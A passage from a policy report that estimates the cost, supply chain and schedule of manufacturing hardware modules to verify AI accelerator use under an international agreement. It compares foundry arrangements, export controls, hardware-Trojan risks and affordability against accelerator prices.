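Several countries can make the small module, and most of them could make a 28 nm large module too. Mainland China and Taiwan together have most of the world's foundry capacity at 28 nm and older. By most estimates mainland China has roughly a third, while the United States has a small share.

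| Place | Foundries and plants that could make the modules |
|---|---|
| Mainland China | SMIC; the Hua Hong group; UMC in Xiamen; TSMC in Nanjing |
| Taiwan | TSMC; UMC; PSMC, mostly for older processes |
| United States | GlobalFoundries in New York State; Samsung in Texas; SkyWater for 65 nm and older |
| Europe | GlobalFoundries in Dresden; ESMC, also in Dresden, from late 2027; X-FAB for older processes |
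| Elsewhere | TSMC in Japan; Samsung in South Korea; UMC in Singapore |

Either side would have enough capacity to make the modules at home. If two plants split 20 million large modules a year, each would process about 1,450 wafers a month, less than 5% of the capacity of UMC's Xiamen plant.

China's mature-chip industry is also growing. *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* (Gao, Yockey and Chertouh, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, puts state-backed investment in older chips at more than $40 billion since 2014. The memo argues for American industrial policy against Chinese competition, so its tone is partisan, but it concedes that American sanctions have not reduced China's output of chips at 28 nm and older.

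Differences in foundry prices between countries have little effect on the module's cost. Some Chinese foundries offered a 40% discount on the $3,000 wafer price in 2024. At that discount, the silicon would cost $3.10 for a large module and 69 cents for a small one. If an American plant charged 50% more than $3,000, the silicon would cost $7.80 and $1.73. The American premium is an assumption, because foundries rarely publish prices, but even a doubling of the $3,000 price would add only $5.20 to a large module. Chinese discounts have probably shrunk since 2024, now that foundries are raising prices.

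### Export controls, tariffs and other barriers

American export controls on chipmaking equipment concentrate on plants that make logic chips at 16/14 nm or finer, so a Chinese foundry can legally make either module at 28 nm. However, SMIC has been on the US Commerce Department's restricted list since 2020, and American suppliers need a license to sell to it. According to Gao and colleagues, SMIC can also make 14 nm chips, but it depends on machines from the Netherlands and Japan. A treaty that relied on a Chinese 14 nm plant could fail if either country refused to send spare parts.

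The controls matter more for a large module at 16/12 nm. In January 2025 the United States told foundries to presume that chips this advanced are restricted AI chips. A foundry or approved packaging company can rebut the presumption by confirming that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A verification module would have far fewer, but a Chinese designer ordering it from TSMC would still need that confirmation. This is another reason to keep a shared design at 28 nm, even though the fast ports would be difficult to build there.

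Design software is another weak point. Gao and colleagues name two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, as the only major suppliers, although Germany's Siemens owns a third. For several weeks in 2025 Washington required licenses for sales of such software to China, then dropped the requirement. The memo proposes hosting the software on American servers, so that the United States could cut off Chinese users and learn about their designs. Chinese engineers could hardly trust a module designed on those servers. They could use Chinese design tools for mature chips, and each side could check the other's layout with its own software.

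The United States raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% in January 2025. In December 2025 it announced an additional tariff on Chinese chips, set at zero until June 2027. A 50% tariff adds $1 to a finished small chip and about $7.60 to a large one. The same rate on the complete module, with its board and enclosure, would add about $10 for a module with the small chip and $58 for one with the large chip. Importing bare chips and assembling the modules locally would avoid most of that. A government that bought the modules itself would be paying the tariff to its own treasury, and the agreement could exempt the modules.

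From December 2027, American law bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory makers. Modules that SMIC made for American data centers could fall under the ban if those data centers served the government. In that case, Congress would have to make an exception or the parties would have to use another Chinese foundry. Both countries' controls on trade in encryption products would also cover the modules, because they sign records and encrypt traffic.

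China has similar suspicions about American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. A government that reacts this way to an ordinary commercial chip would need a good deal of evidence that an American monitoring device was safe before installing one beside each of its accelerators.

A shared design protects the parties against a cutoff only if each state can do every step itself, including packaging and key loading. The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in the Netherlands, shows how quickly a divided supply chain can break. Nexperia makes wafers in Europe and packages most of its chips in China. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of the company, China blocked exports of the packaged chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

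### Whether rival states can trust the same chip

Petrie and colleagues prefer a joint design for FlexHEG. They want the device to be open source and its supply chain to be monitored until every party is satisfied. Aarne and Petrie would not simply adopt a commercial security chip, because designers hurry to release products before their competitors do and few customers can judge how secure a chip is. An open project such as OpenTitan avoids some of these problems, but suspicious states may worry that its designers hid a subtle weakness. Many people have suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards in that way.

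They propose that engineers from both sides design the device together and justify every choice. A choice that nobody could justify would look like a backdoor. If designing the small module from scratch doubled its engineering cost, that would add $7.5 million, or about 13 cents per module across 60 million modules.

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya advises giving up on jointly trusted chips, and his advice covers any chip that the relying party did not make and assemble at home. His main reason is that nobody can prove a chip contains no Trojan, and he cites one that researchers built by altering only a chip's impurities. A trustworthy processor would not be enough, because the transceiver that feeds it data contains a complicated chip of its own. He says that hardening such parts takes years and expensive facilities, even when only one country's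 security agencies have to trust the result.

Cankaya supports this with the history of nuclear verification. Inspectors sometimes need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it is built. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation and displays only a yes or a no. The host fears that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the answer. A verification module raises the same two fears.

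The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 and demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has used them. Researchers at Princeton later built a prototype around a 1970s processor of the type used in early home computers, reasoning that nobody making chips then would have thought to sabotage a future warhead inspection. Cankaya considers three decades of such work largely a failure and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

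This record is discouraging, but few states had a pressing need for such a chip. Only a handful of researchers worked on it, and negotiators could usually limit missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count, instead of warheads. A serious AI agreement might attract much more money and talent, but a module that inspects network traffic is far more complicated than a device that displays yes or no.

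Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about the nuclear record. The strongest verification systems in each of three kinds of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. All grew out of weaker systems, some of which had missed major violations. Baker concludes that preparation could reduce the problems of checking AI chips to ones that arms control has already managed.

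However, Baker's list of preparations includes developing secure and affordable ways to check the hardware, so he assumes progress on the problem that Cankaya considers close to hopeless. His argument better supports starting with a limited system and strengthening it later.

Ilhan and colleagues also take a middle position. They agree that no single countermeasure is enough, and Cankaya and colleagues cite them on this point to argue against jointly trusted chips. But Ilhan and colleagues propose combining several checks, applying the strictest ones to the most critical chips, and having neutral authorities carry them out. A module made in the millions for one purpose would be an obvious candidate for the strictest checks.

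A reader of Cankaya's draft disputed his example of altered impurities, arguing that testing the chip's random numbers would expose this particular attack. That is probably too optimistic, because the best-known version of the attack weakened a random number generator whose output still passed standard statistical tests.

Cankaya argues that a state trying to stay hidden has to succeed every time, while the defender needs to catch it only once. The same is true of a saboteur in a chip plant, which supports Aarne and Petrie's view. They point out that the saboteur would have to get past the inspectors, the random allocation, the tests and the final sampling. They think even imperfect checks of this kind would make sabotaging production harder than other attacks. But until inspectors can reliably detect altered impurities, Cankaya has the stronger case for any chip whose failure would be catastrophic.

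The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Aarne and Petrie accept redundant chips from rival blocs as an option if states cannot cooperate on one design. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add another layer of protection to their gateway, although the gateway does not depend on them.

The remaining difference is mostly about enforcement. If a module only reports what happened, each side can compare the reports on its own computer, as in the gateway design. But if the module has to block forbidden computations, both sides must trust the component that decides whether the accelerator runs. Aarne and Petrie say the redundant version still needs a mutually trusted enclosure around the comparison mechanism, possibly several nested enclosures from different blocs. Cankaya's approach avoids this problem because it does not try to control the accelerator.

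### What each view implies for cost

At the accelerator, using one module that all parties trust is much cheaper than pairing it with a second. Adding a second module at 20 million monitoring points a year would cost at least $400 million a year for the small design and $2.3 billion for the large one. Supervising one shared plant and taking chips apart would cost about $20–30 million. Reserving a set of machines would cost $290 million a year, which is still less than a second small module. A new plant would cost $800 million a year, about a third as much as a second large module.

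Putting both chips on one board narrows the gap. The second chip would cost about $40 million a year for the small design and $300 million for the large one. For the small module, that is not much more than supervision and sampling would cost, and each side could watch the other's plant less closely.

Pairing is affordable at gateways because there are few of them. An FPGA and its transceivers cost about $5,900 in Cankaya's gateway budget and serve about 1,330 accelerators, so a second set costs about $4.40 per accelerator. This fits Cankaya's target of keeping verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Two large modules per accelerator would cost $310, or 1.2% of the price of an H100 and 11% of the price of a TPU v5e.

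His rule that each side should rely only on domestic chips could raise the price. AMD, the largest supplier of FPGAs, has them made in Taiwan, so the United States would have to relax the rule or find a domestic source. Chinese companies make 28 nm FPGAs, which would probably be slower than AMD's best.

Beyond the hardware, cross-checking would require an agreed procedure for finding out why two devices disagreed, since a mismatch could mean cheating, a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. According to Cankaya, a malicious device could also leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a mismatch, so the parties would have to limit the number of mismatches they tolerate.

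Rerunning computations exactly could be costly too. One reader objected that keeping an entire data center's software repeatable would slow it down and require constant retesting. Cankaya replied that common software for running finished models is already repeatable under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. If training slowed by 1%, the owner of a $25,000 accelerator would lose about $250 of computing over its life, more than a large module costs.

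## Total cost of each arrangement at three volumes

At 20 million modules a year, an existing foundry could supply small modules for $41–43 each and large ones for $157–160, including installation. These prices hold with or without inspectors watching, and whether one state makes the modules or two do. A new plant that makes nothing else would raise the price to about $80 for a small module and $195 for a large one. At 1 million modules a year, such a plant would raise the price of a small module 17-fold.

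These totals combine the following estimates.

| Cost | Small module | Large module | Section that derives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and installing one module | $40 | $155 | What each module costs |
| One 28 nm design | $15.5 million | $42.5 million | Mask sets and design costs |
| Moving the design to a second foundry | $9 million | $22 million | Rival states |
| Taking 3,000 chips apart | $6 million a year | $19 million a year | Reserved runs |
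| Supervising a shared plant | $15 million a year, plus 25% on wafers | The same | Reserved runs |
| Reserved machines | $290 million a year | The same | Reserved runs |
| New plant | $800 million a year | The same | Reserved runs |

The tables below spread design costs over three years of production and plant costs over five. They include the cost of one sample of dismantled chips a year. A pilot of 10,000 modules would use a sample of only 300, but its costs would still include a full batch of 25 wafers and a key-loading station that is idle most of the year. Each cell gives the cost per installed module, with the total yearly cost in brackets.

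| Small module (estimates) | 10,000 a year | 1 million a year | 20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle runs | $680 ($7 million) | Not possible | Not possible |
| Ordinary foundry order | $670 ($7 million) | $51 ($51 million) | $41 ($810 million) |
| Supervised batches | $1,170 ($12 million) | $57 ($57 million) | $42 ($830 million) |
| Supervised batches in two states | $2,030 ($20 million) | $65 ($65 million) | $43 ($850 million) |
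| Reserved machines | $31,000 ($310 million) | $355 ($355 million) | $55 ($1.1 billion) |
| Reserved machines in two states | $62,000 ($620 million) | $660 ($660 million) | $70 ($1.4 billion) |
| New plant | $83,000 ($830 million) | $880 ($880 million) | $81 ($1.6 billion) |
| New plants in two states | $166,000 ($1.7 billion) | $1,710 ($1.7 billion) | $122 ($2.4 billion) |

| Large module (estimates) | 10,000 a year | 1 million a year | 20 million a year |
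|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle runs | $2,020 ($20 million) | Not possible | Not possible |
| Ordinary foundry order | $1,810 ($18 million) | $188 ($188 million) | $157 ($3.1 billion) |
| Supervised batches | $2,310 ($23 million) | $195 ($195 million) | $159 ($3.2 billion) |
| Supervised batches in two states | $3,600 ($36 million) | $207 ($207 million) | $160 ($3.2 billion) |
| Reserved machines | $32,000 ($320 million) | $490 ($490 million) | $167 ($3.3 billion) |
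| Reserved machines in two states | $64,000 ($640 million) | $800 ($800 million) | $183 ($3.7 billion) |
| New plant | $84,000 ($840 million) | $1,010 ($1.0 billion) | $193 ($3.9 billion) |
| New plants in two states | $168,000 ($1.7 billion) | $1,840 ($1.8 billion) | $235 ($4.7 billion) |

(The two-state rows assume that both plants make one shared design. Board, enclosure and installation costs stay the same at every volume, which makes the pilot look somewhat cheaper than it would be.)

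Most of the cost of a pilot is design. In an ordinary order for 10,000 small modules, each module costs $670, of which $517 is the parties' design bill. Shuttle runs are possible only if a broker will supply 10,000 copies, and they save nothing over three years because the parties would have to buy a new place every year.

The yearly bills also don't show when the money is due. The parties would spend $15.5 million or $42.5 million on an ordinary order before the first module arrives. They would need another $3 billion for a new plant.

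The costs in these tables are much less certain than the order of the rows. A small module could cost anywhere from $13 to $130, but every row includes the same board, enclosure and installation, so an error in their cost shifts all the totals together.

### One large module from wafer to server

If the parties order 20 million large modules a year from a shared plant under supervision, the foundry processes 34,500 wafers, each yielding about 580 working dies.

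| Step (estimates) | Cost per module | Running total | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die, from a $3,000 wafer | $5.20 | $5.20 | $104 million |
| Foundry's 25% charge for disruption | $1.30 | $6.50 | $26 million |
| Packaging | $6.00 | $12.50 | $120 million |
| Testing and key loading | $4.00 | $16.50 | $80 million |
| Circuit board and other parts | $80.00 | $96.50 | $1,600 million |
| Enclosure around the module | $20.00 | $116.50 | $400 million |
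| Installation | $40.00 | $156.50 | $800 million |
| Inspectors in the plant | $0.75 | $157.25 | $15 million |
| Taking 3,000 chips apart | $0.93 | $158.18 | $19 million |
| Share of the design cost | $0.71 | $158.89 | $14 million |

The module costs 0.6% of the $26,000 that Epoch AI estimates a buyer paid for an H100 in 2025. Wafers, inspectors, dismantled chips and design together account for about $9, less than 6% of the module's cost. The circuit board and installation account for three quarters, so they are the best place to start cutting costs, and neither depends on who makes the chip.

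### Four yardsticks for "affordable"

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya aims to keep the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. These limits are his guess at what governments and companies will accept, and he gives no evidence for either number. He adds that paying far more would be sensible if it averted a catastrophe.

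The limits cover the whole verification system, including the facility for rerunning computations and the defenses against hidden signals. MIRI puts the cost of parts alone for those defenses at under 1% of the cluster's cost. A large module at 0.6% could therefore be within the 1% limit while the whole system exceeds it.

A limit set as a percentage of an accelerator's price changes with that price, and prices have changed a lot. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or H200 cost $22,000–30,000 in 2025 and that a GB300, the later Blackwell GPU in its rack version, cost $38,000–49,000. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports Bank of America's estimate of about $6 million for a 72-GPU rack of Nvidia's newer Rubin generation, or about $83,000 per GPU including its share of the processors, networking and cooling.

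Chinese accelerators have become more expensive too. According to Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, Huawei raised the price of its newest card, the Ascend 950DT, by 20–50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. The German article *Huawei-Aktie* converts that to about $37,300 and puts the price of the older 910C at about $16,400.

| Accelerator | Approximate price | Small module, supervised ($42) | Large module, supervised ($159) | Large module, new plants in two states ($235) |
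|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin, with its share of the rack | $83,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Nvidia GB300 | $43,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $37,300 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | $26,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 1.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
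| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 1.6% | 5.9% | 8.7% |

At full volume, every arrangement passes the 10% test on all of these accelerators. The chips that fail the 1% test are mostly Google's and Amazon's, partly because of how the prices are measured. Those two companies build chips mainly for themselves, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, while an Nvidia price includes Nvidia's large profit. An outside customer would pay more for a TPU, so the module would be a smaller share of the price.

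All these prices except Rubin's leave out most of the server, the network and the building, costs that Epoch AI calls substantial. The prices also change for reasons unrelated to verification. The 910C cost about $13,400 at the start of 2026, when a large module would have been 1.2% of its price. Higher memory prices alone have since raised the chip's price enough to reduce that share to 1.0%.

**Yearly spending on data centers.** *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. Building new plants in two states and making a large module for every accelerator would cost $4.7 billion a year, or 0.6% of that total. Microsoft cut its plan by more than this in October, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Spending may grow further. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record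 ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for 2027.

But capital spending also buys land, buildings and power equipment, and these four companies are not the only buyers of accelerators, so spending on the chips is a stricter measure. It was about $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. Supervised large modules would cost 1.6% of that. This is well above their share of the price of an H100 because, in the first three years, two of every five modules would go onto accelerators that their owners bought earlier.

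Neither figure shows whether the companies have money to spare. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. They could still pay for modules, but they would have a reason to argue about paying.

Baker compared the interruptions from inspecting AI chips with those that states accepted for nuclear inspections. He assumed that each nuclear power plant loses two days of production a year to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, which totals 0.002% of gross world product. For AI chips he got 0.006%, using the deliberately extreme assumption that they produce all of the world's output. He calls the figures extremely rough.

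Assuming gross world product is about $115 trillion, 0.002% of it is $2.3 billion a year. Supervised small modules would cost about a third of that, and supervised large modules would cost about 40% more than $2.3 billion.

Baker's comparison omits the cost of manufacturing the hardware and any slowdown in computing. In his method, inspectors examine 0.023% of all chips each year, and each examination takes 100 chips out of use for a day. For today's 24 million accelerators, that is about 5,500 examinations and 550,000 lost accelerator-days a year. A $26,000 accelerator that lasts four years costs about $18 a day, so these interruptions would cost about $10 million a year, while manufacturing the modules would cost at least 80 times as much.

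At his figure of two days lost a year, the owner of a $26,000 accelerator would lose about $140 of its value over a four-year working life, which is close to the cost of a large module. If his guess of two days is right, states have accepted a burden of about this proportion before.

Baker notes that developing countries worried that stronger nuclear inspections would use up money meant for technical assistance. The nuclear powers volunteered their commercial plants for inspection, which eased fears that other countries would be at a disadvantage. An AI agreement that charged owners a flat $159 per accelerator would raise the same question of fairness, because the fee would be almost ten times as large a share of the price of a TPU v5e as of an H100.

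### What would change the ranking

A larger chip raises the cost of every arrangement but doesn't change their order from cheapest to most expensive. Doubling the large module's die to 200 mm² would raise its price at a supervised foundry from $159 to about $167. Production would also take about 6,600 wafers a month, more than the 5,000-wafer plant could process, so the parties would have to build a larger one.

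A dedicated line never becomes cheaper than buying from a foundry, because foundry wafers cost so little. The $290 million a year for reserved machines works out to $8,400 per wafer at the large module's volume. Foundries would have to charge 2.8 times the current $3,000 before reserving machines saved money, but the increases announced or rumored for 2027 are 10–40%. Even if the parties got a plant for free, running it would cost them about $10 per module, while the foundry charges $6.50 for the finished die, including the 25% added for disruption.

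The number of modules per accelerator affects total cost more than any other input. Using one small module per eight-accelerator server, instead of one per accelerator, would reduce the number needed from about 21 million a year to 2.7 million. Buying these from a supervised foundry would cost about $125 million a year. Building a new plant for them would raise that to $940 million, more than the $830 million it would cost to put a small module from a shared plant on every accelerator.

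With more than one module per accelerator, a single shared design made in two new plants becomes the cheaper arrangement. It costs $235 per accelerator, while two large modules from different states cost about $310.

Gateways would not require any custom wafers. They would use about 16,000 FPGAs a year, which would cost about $94 million at $5,900 each, including transceivers.

**Enclosure and installation.** Enclosure and installation costs are the same in every row, so they don't change the order, but the higher they are, the smaller the relative price difference between plants. At the bottom of its range, a small module would cost $15 from a supervised foundry and $54 from a new plant. At the top, it would cost about $131 and $169. If the parties also put a $300 enclosure around each accelerator, a large module would cost about $440 from a shared plant and $470 from a new one. A party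 that cared about exclusivity might then reasonably pay the extra 8%.

If engineers found a flaw in the circuit after three years, with 60 million modules installed, correcting the chip would cost about $2.5 million for the small module and $4.5 million for the large one. Replacing the installed modules would cost about $3.7 billion for the small module and $12 billion for the large one. These totals include installation at twice the average cost used in the tables, because every replacement is a retrofit. One such replacement every ten years would cost an average of $1.2 billion a year for the large module, which is more than the yearly cost of a new plant.

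A shared foundry would also recover faster. If it agreed to, it could make 60 million large modules in a year on about 8,600 wafers a month, while the 5,000-wafer plant could make at most 35 million. Using two different designs would not lower the expected cost, because twice as many designs could turn out to be flawed, but if one were, half the modules would keep working while the parties replaced the other half.

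A dedicated plant costs about $826 million a year, including its inspectors, however few modules it makes. At 20 million modules a year, that is $41 per module. In the low case for accelerator shipments, demand settles at 13 million a year after the retrofit, and the cost rises to $64 per module. If demand then halved, the cost would be $127 per module. If shipments fell, a foundry customer with a take-or-pay contract would lose at most $104 million a year with the large module, and could commit to less in the next contract.

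Accelerator volumes do not look likely to fall soon. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 25, up 21% from the previous quarter. Customers renewing long rentals of the older Hopper GPUs agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. That suggests owners will keep old accelerators running longer, so more of them would need retrofitting. However, revenue can rise while unit shipments stay flat, and some buyers can't buy Nvidia's equipment without its financial backing. One good quarter is therefore not enough reason to commit to a five-year plant.

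### Time to the first million modules

An affordable module could still arrive too late. The schedule below starts when engineers begin work on the small module and allows two years for design, three months for the first chips, six months to test and correct them, and four months to make a million.

| Arrangement (estimates) | Years to the first million small modules | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
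| Shuttle runs | Never | Too few chips per run |
| Ordinary order for an existing security chip | About 1 | Adapting firmware, then ordinary production |
| Ordinary order for a new chip | About 3 | Design |
| Supervised batches | 3 to 3¼ | Design, with inspection rules agreed meanwhile |
| Supervised batches in two states | 3, or 3½ to 4 if both plants must contribute | Moving the layout to the second foundry |
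| Reserved machines | 3 to 4 | Delivery of machines |
| New plant | 4 to 4½ | Construction |
| New plants in two states | 4 to 5 | The slower of the two sites |

(The large module would take about six months longer wherever design sets the pace. The plant rows assume that construction starts on the same day as design.)

If work on a new chip began in January 2027, the millionth module would leave a shared foundry in early 2030. Building a new plant would add a year or more. During that year chipmakers would ship at least 12 million more accelerators without modules, and technicians would have to retrofit them later. Retrofitting costs about $35 more per small module and $70 more per large one than fitting modules on the assembly line, or $420 million and $840 million for 12 million accelerators. For the large module, a year's delay would cost about as much as running the plant for a year.

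*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for hardware that does not depend on new, unproven technology, from supply chains that already exist and can expand quickly. That requirement would rule out every row except possibly the second. An existing security chip meets it, but the chip can only sign readings from simple sensors, and neither side would have designed it with the other watching. The parties could avoid waiting for a new design by paying for it before they have an agreement. Designing the small module would cost $15.5 million, about what a supervised foundry would charge for one week's output at full volume, so a government that thought an agreement even slightly likely could justify starting early.
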